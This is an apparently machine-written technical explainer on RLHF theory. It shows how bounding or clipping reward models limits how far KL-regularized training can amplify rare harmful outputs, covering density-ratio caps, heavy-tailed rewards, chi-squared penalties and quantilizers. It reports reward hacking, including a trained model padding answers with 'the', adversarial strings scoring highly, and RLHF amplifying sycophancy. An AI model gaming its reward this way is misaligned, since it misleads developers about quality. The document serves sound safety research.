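# Bounding or transforming reward models to limit how much KL-regularized training can amplify harmful outputs

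## How does a bounded reward limit the harm that training can add?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model to produce more of the responses people prefer. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to score responses, and then train the language model to earn high scores. The scores only approximate what people want, and training hard against them can favour bad responses that score well, which researchers call reward hacking. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. With that penalty, the ideal result of training has an exact formula. If the reward also has a highest and a lowest value, the formula implies a limit on how much more likely training can make any output, including outputs nobody thought to test for.

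### The reward model

A policy is a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. The reference policy, π0, is the language model before reward training; in the usual pipeline developers have already fine-tuned it on example responses. They sample two responses to the same prompt from it, and a rater picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry reward model, the most common kind according to the RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, links these choices to scores. If r(y) is the score of response y, the probability that a rater prefers y1 to y2 is

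exp(r(y1)) / (exp(r(y1)) + exp(r(y2))).

Only the difference between the two scores matters here. A lead of 1 point means that raters choose the response about 73% of the time, and a lead of 5 points means more than 99%. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to fit the scores, which is to add a final linear layer that outputs a single number to the fine-tuned language model, then adjust the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This method doesn't limit the scores, because a linear layer can output any number, and where raters always agree about a pair, the fit keeps improving as the gap between the scores widens.

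### The objective and its optimum

The language model then trains on the objective

E[r] − β·KL(π ‖ π0),

where E[r] is the average reward of the policy π. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π0(y)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The weight β sets the price of divergence, so a small β means strong optimization. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the outputs from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

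To find the best policy, define for each prompt

π*(y) = π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Z, the partition function, is the average of exp(r/β) under π0, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π0(y)) + β·log Z. Put this expression for r into the objective and the terms in π0 cancel:

E[r] − β·KL(π ‖ π0) = β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second is a KL divergence with a minus sign in front. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero when the two distributions match, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that the proof needs nothing more, apart from some conditions that keep the averages finite. Z must be finite, which is always true when the reward has an upper bound. The formula is much older than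 language models, and Dymetman traces its history in statistical physics and control theory, remarking that the fine-tuning literature largely rediscovered it. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) explains that replacing the penalty with a hard limit on KL leads to the same family of solutions whenever the limit binds.

The policy π* is the exponential tilt of π0. *Lecture 10* of Lambert's course on post-training calls it the "reward-tilted reference". It reweights each response's probability under π0 by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward. At β = 0.1, if one response scores one point above another, the ratio of their probabilities grows by a factor of exp(10), about 22,000. Real training algorithms only approximate π*, so the guarantees below strictly apply only to the ideal optimum.

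### From a density ratio to a bound on harm

The density ratio π(y)/π0(y) is the factor by which a policy changes the probability of a response. For the tilt it equals exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Suppose that no response to a given prompt has a density ratio above some number C, the density-ratio cap. Let H be any set of harmful responses and let p, the base harm rate, be the probability that π0 produces one of them. Every response in H has at most C times its old probability, so adding them up gives

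π*(H) ≤ C·p.

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, use the same step in a different setting. They compare a model with a "safe" one that never saw a protected work, and bound the chance of copying by the cap times the chance that the safe model produces the text by accident. The argument is attractive for safety because it holds for any H, so nobody has to list the harmful outputs in advance or find out which of them the reward model overrates.

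A bounded reward supplies such a cap. Let a be the lowest reward and a + R the highest, so that R is the reward range. The numerator exp(r(y)/β) is then at most exp((a + R)/β). Z is an average of quantities that are all at least exp(a/β), so Z is at least exp(a/β) too. Dividing one by the other,

density ratio ≤ exp(R/β).

Kang (2026) states the two-sided version of the bound in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*. If the reward is between −B and B, then R = 2B and the density ratio is between exp(−2B/β) and exp(2B/β).

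The product C·p can exceed 1, which is a sign that it wastes something. A better form comes from the odds of harm, p/(1−p). Write m1 for the average of exp(r/β) over the harmful responses of π0, and m0 for its average over the harmless ones. Tilting gives the harmful responses a total weight of p·m1 and the harmless ones (1−p)·m0, so the odds of harm under π* are

p/(1−p) × m1/m0.

Both averages lie between exp(a/β) and exp((a + R)/β), so their ratio is at most exp(R/β). Training can therefore multiply the odds of harm by at most this factor. No tighter bound is possible from R and β alone, because a reward model that gave every harmful response the top score and every other response the bottom score would reach this one exactly. The bound on the odds has the following effect for a rare harm and a common one.

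| R/β | Largest growth in the odds | Most harm if p is one in a million | Most harm if p is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 in a million | 23% |
| 4.6 | about 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 92% |
| 10 | about 22,000 | 2.2% | 99.96% |
| 14 | about 1.2 million | 55% | over 99.99% |

The bound grows exponentially with R/β, so increasing R/β from 4.6 to 14 turns a useful bound on the rare harm into a nearly uninformative one.

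A worst case of this kind matters because reward models don't reliably score bad responses below good ones. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies sycophancy in the form of agreeing with a user's false belief. Its exact formula for the change in a behaviour's probability under the tilt, p(1−p)(m1−m0)/Z, is equivalent to the odds expression above. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions on which the user pushes a wrong answer, instructed a model to write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement earned the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. When they then sampled several ordinary responses and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose with the number of samples on those prompts and fell on the others. Average scores indicate the direction of change only under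 weak optimization, because the paper also shows that a few very high-scoring bad responses can dominate m1 as β shrinks. A bound on the reward limits this effect.

Because the bound is two-sided, training can also reduce the odds of harm by at most a factor of exp(R/β). If 10% of the responses to a prompt are harmful under π0 and R/β is 4.6, the ideal optimum still produces harm about once in 900 responses, even if the reward model makes no mistakes. Some probability of harm remains under any KL penalty. For example, the optimum in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) keeps some probability on bad outputs whenever the original model has some. A tight bound on the reward increases the probability that remains.

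### Why a limit on KL is not enough

Developers often control the KL divergence more directly than the reward range. Lambert recounts that in the first work to apply RLHF to language models, researchers picked a target KL and adjusted β to keep the run near it. Practitioners still watch the KL curve during training. But a small KL does not necessarily limit harm the way a small cap on the reward does.

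Suppose a developer knows only that KL(π ‖ π0) ≤ ε, and let q be the probability of harm under π. Sorting all responses into just two classes, harmful and harmless, can only lower the divergence between the policies (the data-processing inequality). So

q·ln(q/p) + (1−q)·ln((1−q)/(1−p)) ≤ ε.

The part q·ln q + (1−q)·ln(1−q) is never below −ln 2, and the part (1−q)·ln(1/(1−p)) is never negative. What remains is q·ln(1/p) ≤ ε + ln 2, or

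q ≤ (ε + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

*Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) proves this inequality for any event and any two distributions. If the base harm rate is one in a million and ε = 1, the right-hand side is 1.69/13.8, so the inequality permits harm in about 12% of responses. At the same base rate, a density-ratio cap of 100 permits harm in at most one in ten thousand responses.

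Little of that gap comes from a loose proof. Solving the two-class inequality numerically, without dropping any terms, still allows a harmful probability of about 9.5%. A policy reaches this level if it draws one of π0's harmful responses with probability 9.5% and one of its harmless responses otherwise. Its log density ratio is about 11.5 on the harmful responses and −0.1 on the rest, which averages out to a KL of 1. Because KL is an average under the new policy, even a density ratio of almost 100,000 on a tenth of the outputs adds little to it. The policy is also the exponential tilt of π0 for a reward of about 11.6·β on harmful responses and zero on everything else. Ruling it out therefore requires a limit on R/β, because the form of the KL-regularized objective allows it.

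A safer starting model also lowers the two bounds by very different amounts. If developers reduce the base harm rate from one in a million to one in a trillion, the cap of 100 limits the harm rate after training to one in ten billion. The KL bound only falls from 12% to 6%, because it depends on the logarithm of the base rate.

Pinsker's inequality, another standard tool, gives a weaker bound for rare events. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses it to show that training can widen the average gap between proxy reward and true reward by at most M·√(KL/2), where M is the width of the interval that contains the proxy's error. The paper warns that this bound can be loose. When the inequality is applied to the probability of a harmful event, M is 1, so a KL of 1 allows a rise of up to 71 percentage points, however small p was before training.

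KL can support the stronger kind of bound with an added assumption. Vyas and colleagues show that if the log density ratio stays close to its average except with small probability δ, the harm is at most a cap-like factor times p, plus δ. This doesn't help with the policy just described, because its harmful outputs are the ones whose log density ratio is far from the average, so δ would have to include their probability.

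Phan and colleagues note that a reward range of R keeps the KL divergence of the tilt below R/β, so bounding the reward also limits KL. They show that a calculation from the range alone can overestimate the divergence. In a toy problem with eight possible outputs and a fixed reward range, the actual divergence was small when the high rewards fell on outputs that were already likely and much larger when they fell on rare ones, but the range-based limit stayed the same. The factor exp(R/β) likewise ignores which outputs receive high rewards, and tighter caps exist that use more information about the reward.

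### Which reward range counts

Adding the same number f(x) to the reward of every response to a prompt x does not change the optimal policy π*, because the numerator in the formula for π* and the normalizer Z both gain a factor exp(f(x)/β), which cancels. Rafailov and colleagues prove this and also show that the shift leaves all Bradley-Terry preference probabilities unchanged. Comparison data therefore cannot determine the zero point of the reward.

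In the harm bound, R is therefore the range of rewards within a single prompt. A reward model that scores responses between 3 and 5 on one prompt and between −40 and −38 on another has R = 2 on both, although its scores span 45 points overall. Subtracting an average reward, a common step, doesn't change the bound, but multiplying the reward by a constant does. Halving every score has the same effect as doubling β, and it replaces exp(R/β) with its square root. So one can't interpret a reward range without knowing β. When β is zero there is no bound, and Lambert reports that several recent recipes for reasoning models and tool-using agents, including GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have dropped the KL penalty.

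### A bound relative to the reference policy

The bounds so far limit the harm that training can add, but not the harm that π0 already does. If π0 answers some prompt harmfully 20% of the time, a cap of 100 gives a vacuous bound of 2,000%, and the odds form gives 96%, which is hardly better.

Even a well-trained model can have a high base rate p, because p depends on the prompt and users choose the prompt. Vyas and colleagues discuss a prompt that contains a protected text and asks the model to print it. The safe model will comply, so its probability of reproducing the text is close to 1 and the guarantee rules nothing out. They consider this reasonable for copyright, since a word processor does not infringe when someone pastes a text into it. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) criticizes guarantees of this type and proves that a model can satisfy the definition and still enable verbatim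 copying. For harmful outputs, the more critical view seems right, because if a hostile prompt already gets dangerous instructions out of π0, limiting what reward training adds does not prevent the harm.

At the other extreme, a response with probability zero under π0 keeps probability zero under the tilt, whatever its reward. This guarantee has almost no practical value because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, language models usually give every token some probability, so whole responses can be extremely unlikely but not impossible. An unlimited density ratio can raise such a response to any probability below 1. A cap is useful between these extremes, where π0 rarely produces a harm but training might make it common.

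Theoretical work often assumes that the necessary condition holds. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) notes that analyses of RLHF commonly assume bounded density ratios, and it makes the same assumption; Kang assumes a bounded reward. But Bradley-Terry training alone doesn't give a reward model a useful bound, and if the model's scores have heavy tails, KL regularization can fail even when the divergence is small, according to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026). This raises the questions of what training can do to rare harms when the reward has no useful bound, and whether developers can add one afterwards.

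## What goes wrong when the reward has no upper limit?

When the reward has no upper limit, how much training can amplify a rare harm depends on the upper tail of the reward distribution under π0, meaning how quickly high scores become rare. The tail is heavy if the probability of a score above t shrinks more slowly than exp(−ct) for every c > 0, and light otherwise. Stock returns have heavy tails, and the Gaussian distribution has light ones.

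If the reward's tail is heavy, exp(r/β) grows faster than high scores become rare, so Z is infinite at every β and the tilt doesn't exist. If the tail is light but never ends, as with a Gaussian, Z is finite and training has an optimum, but the density ratio exp(r/β)/Z grows without limit as r increases. Z and the largest density ratio are both finite only if the reward has a maximum. Tails that shrink exactly like exp(−ct) are a borderline case. They count as light, but Z is finite only when β is above 1/c, so training has no optimum at lower values of β.

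### Heavy tails defeat the KL penalty

The tail argument comes from *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024). Its Theorem 1 states that if the reward has a heavy tail under π0, some distribution has an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence from π0 as close to zero as you like. Such a distribution can be built by raising the probability of scoring above a high threshold t to c/t. The average reward then rises by at least about c, since a fraction c/t of the responses now score more than t. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t)·log(1/P(r > t)). With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t increases.

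Suppose that P(r > t) = 1/t³ under the reference policy, and that training raises this probability to 10/t. With t at 10,000, one response in 1,000 from the trained policy scores above t, and the KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.02. With t at a million, one response in 100,000 scores above t, and the KL divergence is 0.0003. The average reward rises by about 15 points in both cases.

Theorem 3 extends this to language models, which generate a response token by token and receive a score for the finished text. So if errors in the reward model create a heavy tail, a policy can reach any proxy reward with almost no KL divergence while its real quality stays the same.

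Such a policy misbehaves too rarely to cause disastrous harm, but the same arithmetic allows much larger shifts. If a policy gives the responses above t a total probability of 50%, the average reward rises by about t/2 or more, while the penalty rises by about (β/2)·log(1/P(r > t)), which grows more slowly as t increases. The training objective therefore has no maximum at any β, and the KL penalty doesn't limit how likely the top-scoring responses become.

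Light tails are better behaved. By Theorem 2, a limit on KL then also limits the average reward, and the possible gain shrinks to zero with the KL. Theorem 4 treats the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. If both have light tails, are independent of each other, and quality has no upper limit, then the average quality of the optimum grows without limit as β goes to zero. (This needs tails thinner than exponential, or the optimum disappears on the way.)

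The independence assumption matters a lot, and Kwa and colleagues concede that it seems to fail in practice. They also show that it isn't enough to assume only that the proxy's noise averages to zero at every level of quality. In their counterexample, which meets this weaker assumption, quality follows a bell curve, and the proxy is exact for very good and very bad responses but noisy for middling ones. The noise is wide enough that the highest scores go almost entirely to middling responses, so selecting hard on the proxy doesn't improve quality.

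They remark that a light-tailed or bounded reward prevents the catastrophic failure. The bound has to apply to each response's score, because applying a sigmoid to the average reward leaves the problem in place. They also caution against bounding every reward, since a stock-trading agent with clipped profits would have no incentive to care about huge gains or losses.

In the same paper, Kwa and colleagues produced this failure in a training run. They treated a reward model's score as the true quality and added a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. They then trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, with the sum as the proxy reward, adjusting β to hold the KL near 0.5. The model wrote reasonable text at first but ended up filling its answers with "the", while the proxy reward passed one billion. The run shows that a KL target doesn't stop this kind of hacking,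 but because the error was artificial, we can't tell from it how often this would happen with real reward models.

### A Gaussian reward

Now suppose the reward on one prompt is Gaussian under π0 with standard deviation s. Tilting a Gaussian moves it without changing its width, so the rewards under π* have the same spread and an average higher by s²/β. Of all events with base rate p, the one that gains most consists of the top-scoring fraction p of responses, because they have the largest density ratios. Those responses score at least z standard deviations above the old average, where z is the normal quantile of 1 − p (4.75 for one in a million). Under π* their probability is

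Φ(s/β − z),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The KL divergence of the optimum is s²/(2β²).

| s/β | KL | Most harm if p is one in a million | Most harm if p is one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 87 in a million | 0.8 in a billion |
| 2 | 2 | 0.3% | 0.24 in a million |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4% | 27 in a million |
| 5 | 12.5 | 60% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 50 | over 99.99% | 99.8% |

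At s/β = 2, the rarer harm grows by a factor of about 240,000 and the more common one by about 3,000. The factor keeps growing as p shrinks, so no single cap on it holds for every event. Still, the bound is much tighter than the one from KL alone. At a divergence of 2, the KL inequality from the last section allows harm in 19% of responses, while the Gaussian calculation allows it in 0.3%. At s/β = 10, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 1 and β = 0.1, the Gaussian shape no longer offers any protection.

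Reward hacking can occur without heavy tails, too. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) studies best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. If correct and incorrect answers both have Gaussian scores, then once N is large enough, the selected answer will most likely come from the group with the larger spread, even if that group's average score is lower. The paper's experiments on synthetic data and real reward-model scores are consistent with this prediction.

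The exponential tilt has the same weakness. Suppose harmful responses score 1 point lower on average than harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 1.25 for harmful responses and 1 for harmless ones. Training then multiplies the odds of harm by m1/m0 = exp(−1/β + 0.28/β²). At β = 1 the odds of harm fall by half. Below β = 0.28 they rise, and at β = 0.1 they rise by a factor of about 74 million.

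### Limiting harm without a cap

The Gaussian case has a useful bound at s/β = 2 although the density ratio has no maximum. What makes this possible is that very large density ratios are rare enough. Let M be the average of (π(y)/π0(y))^α under π0, for some α above 1. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the average of a product, gives

π(H) ≤ M^(1/α) · p^(1−1/α).

As α grows, the first factor approaches the density-ratio cap C, and the bound approaches C·p. For α = 2, M equals 1 + χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, so the bound is the square root of p·(1 + χ²). *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* uses the same moments in logarithmic form, as Rényi divergences, which range from KL at α = 1 to the logarithm of the cap at infinite α.

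For the Gaussian reward with s/β = 2 and p of one in a million, the bound is 0.74% at α = 2 and 0.5% at the best choice, α of about 2.6. This is close to the exact answer of 0.3%.

These bounds lie between the density-ratio and KL bounds in the last section. If 1 + χ² is 100, a harm with a base rate of one in a million can reach 1%, compared with one in ten thousand under a density-ratio cap of 100. Reducing the base rate a millionfold reduces the chi-squared bound a thousandfold, whereas it only halved the KL bound. Limiting harm therefore requires some control over large density ratios, though not necessarily a cap. With an unbounded reward, that control depends on the reward's tail, which nobody has fully observed.

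### Tails of actual reward models

Kwa and colleagues sampled 16,000 short texts from Llama 2 7B-chat, scored them with the Starling 7B reward model, and found a roughly normal distribution with no sign of a heavy tail. An OpenAssistant reward model based on Pythia 1.4B also gave roughly normally distributed scores to 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution.

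Random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so they also ran an automated search for token strings that Starling scores too highly. Using the best string it found in 1% of responses would raise a policy's average reward by less than 0.03 and add 13.35 nats of KL divergence, because the string is so improbable.

Newer measurements mostly agree for ordinary responses:

- Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, sampled 5,000 completions from each of two partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem and scored them with Skywork-Reward-V2. The middle of the distribution was irregular, but the upper tail closely followed a Gaussian.
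- *BEACON* (2025) found roughly normal scores from a Nemotron reward model, with occasional outliers on the low side, which don't matter for this problem.
- *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examined four prompts with 8,192 responses each. All four distributions leaned towards low scores (skewness between −0.75 and −0.22), and a creative-writing prompt had more extreme values than a Gaussian would.
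- *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found the opposite skew in every reward model it tested. It scored all possible one-token answers and counted each of them equally, however unlikely a language model would be to give it.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) report in *Best-of-Tails* that tail heaviness varies widely over 500 prompts, which suggests that a tail measured on one prompt is a poor guide to the tail on another. The result isn't clear evidence against light tails, because they first rescale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and by "heavy" they mean that many responses score near the maximum.

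The main weakness of all this evidence is that the samples don't contain the part of the tail that strong optimization depends on. A sample of 5,000 to 30,000 responses shows the distribution out to about four standard deviations. At s/β = 5, the Gaussian optimum concentrates on scores around five standard deviations above the average, which π0 produces about once in 3.5 million responses.

Training can also find high scores that sampling misses. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* also reports that open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. In its experiments, a policy was then trained under a KL penalty to attack Skywork-Reward-V2 with arbitrary token strings. The rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and the score from a second reward model rose at first and then fell. The light tails seen on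 ordinary responses therefore seem to be weak evidence about the responses a strong optimizer will look for.

### Why a finite set of texts doesn't help

Strictly speaking, a language model's reward always has a maximum, because a finite vocabulary and a maximum response length allow only finitely many texts. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, use this fact to justify assuming that some response attains the highest reward, and call the assumption trivial. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a distribution on a finite set can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, but they call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its actual range.

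Limiting the length of responses does give the reward a maximum, but this has no practical value. In the experiment with the word "the", responses had at most 256 tokens, and the proxy reward still passed one billion. No one can find the maximum by checking every possible token sequence either, because Kwa and colleagues put the number of sequences above 10^2000.

A finite set of possible responses caps the density ratio even when the reward is unbounded. No probability exceeds 1, so the cap C is 1/π0(y) for the least likely response y. Every possible harmful event contains at least one response, so its base rate p is at least π0(y). The bound C·p is therefore at least 1, which makes it vacuous for every event. For scale, the adversarial string that Kwa and colleagues tested had a log probability of about −1,340, which allows a density ratio of about 10^582. A useful bound has to come from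 a reward range that is small compared with β, regardless of the number of possible responses.

### A chi-squared penalty instead

Some researchers propose changing the penalty instead of the reward. KL averages the logarithm of the density ratio under π, whereas the chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) point out in *Correlated Proxies* that the chi-squared penalty therefore grows exponentially in the log ratio, while KL grows linearly. The policy from the last section that raised the probability of a harm from one in a million to 9.5% has a KL of only 1 but a chi-squared divergence of about 9,000.

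Their Theorem 5.1 turns this into a guarantee. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy, and measure both rewards in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)) / ρ.

With ρ = 0.8 and χ² = 4, for example, the square root is 1.2, so a policy whose proxy reward rose by 2 standard deviations must have improved the true reward by at least 1 standard deviation. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training can find such a policy, and applying it requires an estimate of ρ. It also bounds only the average true reward, which a one-in-a-million catastrophe hardly affects, so limiting rare harm still requires the moment bound above.

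With a penalty of (β/2)·χ², the optimal density ratio is (r − λ)/β for scores above a threshold λ and zero below it, where λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Above the threshold, the ratio grows linearly with the score. For a Gaussian reward with standard deviation s and s/β = 10, the average reward rises by 1.8 standard deviations, and a harmful event that originally had a one-in-a-million probability can rise to at most 40 in a million. Under a KL penalty with the same β, the average would rise by 10 standard deviations and the harmful event could become nearly certain. A fairer comparison sets β in the KL case so that the average also rises by 1.8 standard deviations. The event's probability can then reach 0.18%, which is still more than 40 times the maximum under chi-squared.

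The restriction applies to good responses too. If π0 solves a hard problem once in a thousand attempts, a policy with density ratios below 20 solves it at most 2% of the time. Hsu and colleagues saw a version of this limitation when they used the two kinds of weighting to choose among up to 1,024 sampled answers. Exponential weighting eventually led to reward hacking, while chi-squared weighting avoided it but stopped improving early, even where the proxy was reliable enough to allow further gains.

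Results from training are encouraging but modest. In the language-model experiment of Laidlaw and colleagues, a larger reward model stood in for true quality. The best chi-squared run scored 16.94 and the best KL run 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the reference policy and 9.16 with no penalty. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between KL runs. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* deliberately made the tail heavy by raising scores to powers as high as the tenth while keeping their order, and found a clearer difference. Quality rose and then collapsed under KL but stayed fairly stable under Rényi penalties of order 2 and above.

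*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2025) combines the two penalties in a method that trains directly on preference data. On a summarization task with β = 0.05 and one pass over the data, the combined method won 56.5% of comparisons and the standard KL-based method won 55.8%. With β = 0.005 and four passes, the figures were 51.6% and 0.5%, so the change matters most when optimization is strong.

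They also show that the combined penalty reduces the largest density ratio from about exp(R/β) to about 1 + R/β. At the optimum, β times (ratio + log ratio) equals the reward up to a constant. Density ratios average 1 under π0, so some response has a ratio of at most 1, and the best response scores at most R higher. For the best response, the ratio plus its logarithm is therefore at most 1 + R/β. With R/β = 10, the cap falls from about 22,000 to 11.

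This cap still depends on R, so with an unbounded reward the density ratio has no maximum under the combined penalty either, although it grows far more slowly. The learning guarantee that Huang and colleagues prove for their method also assumes rewards between 0 and some Rmax, and its error term includes a factor of exp(2·Rmax).

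## Which part of the reward has to be bounded, and how small can the cap be?

Clipping the reward at a ceiling removes the upper tail, whatever its shape was. The reward then has a highest possible value, r_max, though it may still have no lowest one. An upper limit alone is enough to make the density-ratio cap finite. To show this, let g(y) = r_max − r(y) be the shortfall of a response, meaning how far it scores below the top. Dividing the numerator and the normalizer of the tilt by exp(r_max/β) gives

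density ratio = exp(−g(y)/β) / E0[exp(−g/β)],

where E0 is the average under π0. The shortfall is never negative, so the numerator is at most 1, and no density ratio exceeds

C = 1 / E0[exp(−g/β)].

The denominator is an average of numbers between 0 and 1. Each is positive because every response has a finite score, so the average is positive and C is finite.

A lower limit on the reward has little effect on the cap, because a response that scores far below the top already adds almost nothing to the average. C hardly changes if such a response's score falls from −10 to −1,000. However, a lower limit lets the developer calculate a cap without knowing how π0's rewards are distributed.

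A floor also prevents training from reducing the odds of harm by more than a factor of exp(R/β), as the two-sided bound showed. Without a floor, the lower a harmful response scores, the more training can suppress it. Clipping only the top is therefore better if the reward model gives low scores to at least some harmful responses.

### The range, mean and mass caps

The exact value of C depends on the whole reward distribution under π0. Three simpler caps need less information, and each comes from a different lower bound on the average in the denominator.

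The range cap is the factor exp(R/β) from the first section. It uses only the fact that no shortfall exceeds the reward range R.

The mean cap also uses the average reward of π0 on the prompt. By Jensen's inequality, the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. Hence

C ≤ exp((r_max − E0[r])/β).

The average shortfall can't exceed the largest shortfall, so the mean cap is never above the range cap and is often far below it. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the range cap is about 22,000. The mean cap is 7.4 if the average reward under π0 on the prompt is 0.8, and about 3,000 if that average is 0.2. For rewards between −B and B that average zero under π0, as in Kang's analysis, the mean cap is exp(B/β), the square root of the range cap.

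The mass cap uses the share q of π0's responses that reach the top score. These responses have no shortfall, so each contributes 1 to the average, which is therefore at least q. Hence

C ≤ 1/q.

Neither β nor the units of the reward appear in this cap, so rescaling the scores doesn't change it.

A mixed bound is more useful when many responses score close to the top without reaching it. If a share q of the responses score within t points of the top, C is at most exp(t/β)/q. For example, if half of them score within β of the top, C is at most 2e, or about 5.4.

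### One prompt clipped at the 99th percentile

Suppose the proxy rewards for a prompt are Gaussian under π0 with a standard deviation of 1, and β = 0.05. Without clipping, the optimum has a KL divergence of 200, and a harm with a base rate of one in a million can become almost certain. Clipping the rewards at their 99th percentile, 2.33 points above the average, gives q = 1%. The range cap is still infinite because a Gaussian has no lowest value, so the table gives the range cap that would apply if the developer also set a floor at the 1st percentile.

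| β | Range cap (with the floor) | Mean cap | Mass cap | Exact C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 10 | 100 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 11,000 | 106 | 100 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 × 10^20 | 1.3 × 10^10 | 100 | 75 |
| 0.05 | 2.6 × 10^40 | 1.7 × 10^20 | 100 | 87 |

At β = 0.05, the probability of harm can rise from one in a million to at most 87 in a million. The mass cap gives a close bound of 100 in a million, while the bounds from the mean and range caps are vacuous. The KL divergence of the optimum falls from 200 to about 4.3.

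The mass cap isn't always the smallest of the three. At β = 1 the mean cap is ten times smaller than the mass cap, and the two cross near β = 0.5. A developer therefore gets a smaller cap from the average reward when optimization is weak and from the share at the ceiling when it is strong. A developer with many scored samples from π0 can skip all three caps and estimate C directly by averaging exp(−g/β) over the samples.

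A cap of 100 also makes it possible to find some behaviours by testing π0 before training. If the optimum shows a behaviour in 1% of its responses, π0 must already show it in at least 1 in 10,000, which is frequent enough to turn up in a large sample.

### Quantilizers

As β goes to zero, exp(−g/β) goes to zero for every response below the ceiling and stays at 1 for the others. The tilt therefore approaches π0 conditioned on reaching the ceiling, which keeps only the top q of π0's responses, in their original proportions. In the example, the optimum at β = 0.05 is already close to this limit, with 87% of its probability on responses at the ceiling and most of the rest just below it.

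Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the same rule for AI agents in general in a 2016 workshop paper. Her agent, the quantilizer, ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, such as how likely a person would be to take each action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, illustrates the problem using the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market without considering whether it will cause a crash.

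Taylor's argument about harm doesn't require the designer to know what the utility function leaves out. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, where c is any nonnegative function. A q-quantilizer takes each action with at most 1/q times its base probability. Multiplying by c(a) and summing over all actions shows that its expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, or 10 times for q = 0.1. If harmful actions cost 1 and all others cost 0, this is the bound C·p again. The general form also covers severity, since worse harms can have higher costs.

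One objection to agents that settle for a good-enough result is that they might build a second AI that maximizes without restraint, since that is an effective way to get a good result. A quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely to do this as an agent that samples from the base distribution.

Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected utility. The guarantee has to hold even for a cost that falls on a single action, so no action may have more than 1/q times its base probability. The best policy under this restriction gives the highest-ranked actions their full allowance until the probabilities add up to 1, as a quantilizer does. Clipping with a small β therefore gets the most proxy reward possible under a given cap. Relaxing the cap brings diminishing returns. With a Gaussian proxy, the average unclipped reward is 1.75 standard deviations above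 the overall average for the top 10% of responses (a cap of 10), 2.67 for the top 1% (a cap of 100), and 3.37 for the top 0.1% (a cap of 1,000).

A limit on expected cost doesn't guarantee good overall performance. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, treats true performance as the proxy reward plus an unstated part whose average under the base distribution is at least −k. A q-quantilizer's expected loss from the unstated part is at most k/q if that part contains only costs, but this bound no longer holds if it can also contain unlimited benefits.

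Benefits can offset costs in the base distribution's average. Suppose 1% of its actions do damage worth −1,000 and another 1% do good worth +1,000. The unstated part averages zero, so the base distribution looks harmless. If the top 1% by proxy reward happen to be the damaging actions, a 0.01-quantilizer loses 1,000 every time. The bound allows this, because the expected cost is no more than 100 times the base cost of 10. MIRI lists this situation, in which ordinary actions have very high or very low utility, among the known weaknesses of quantilizers.

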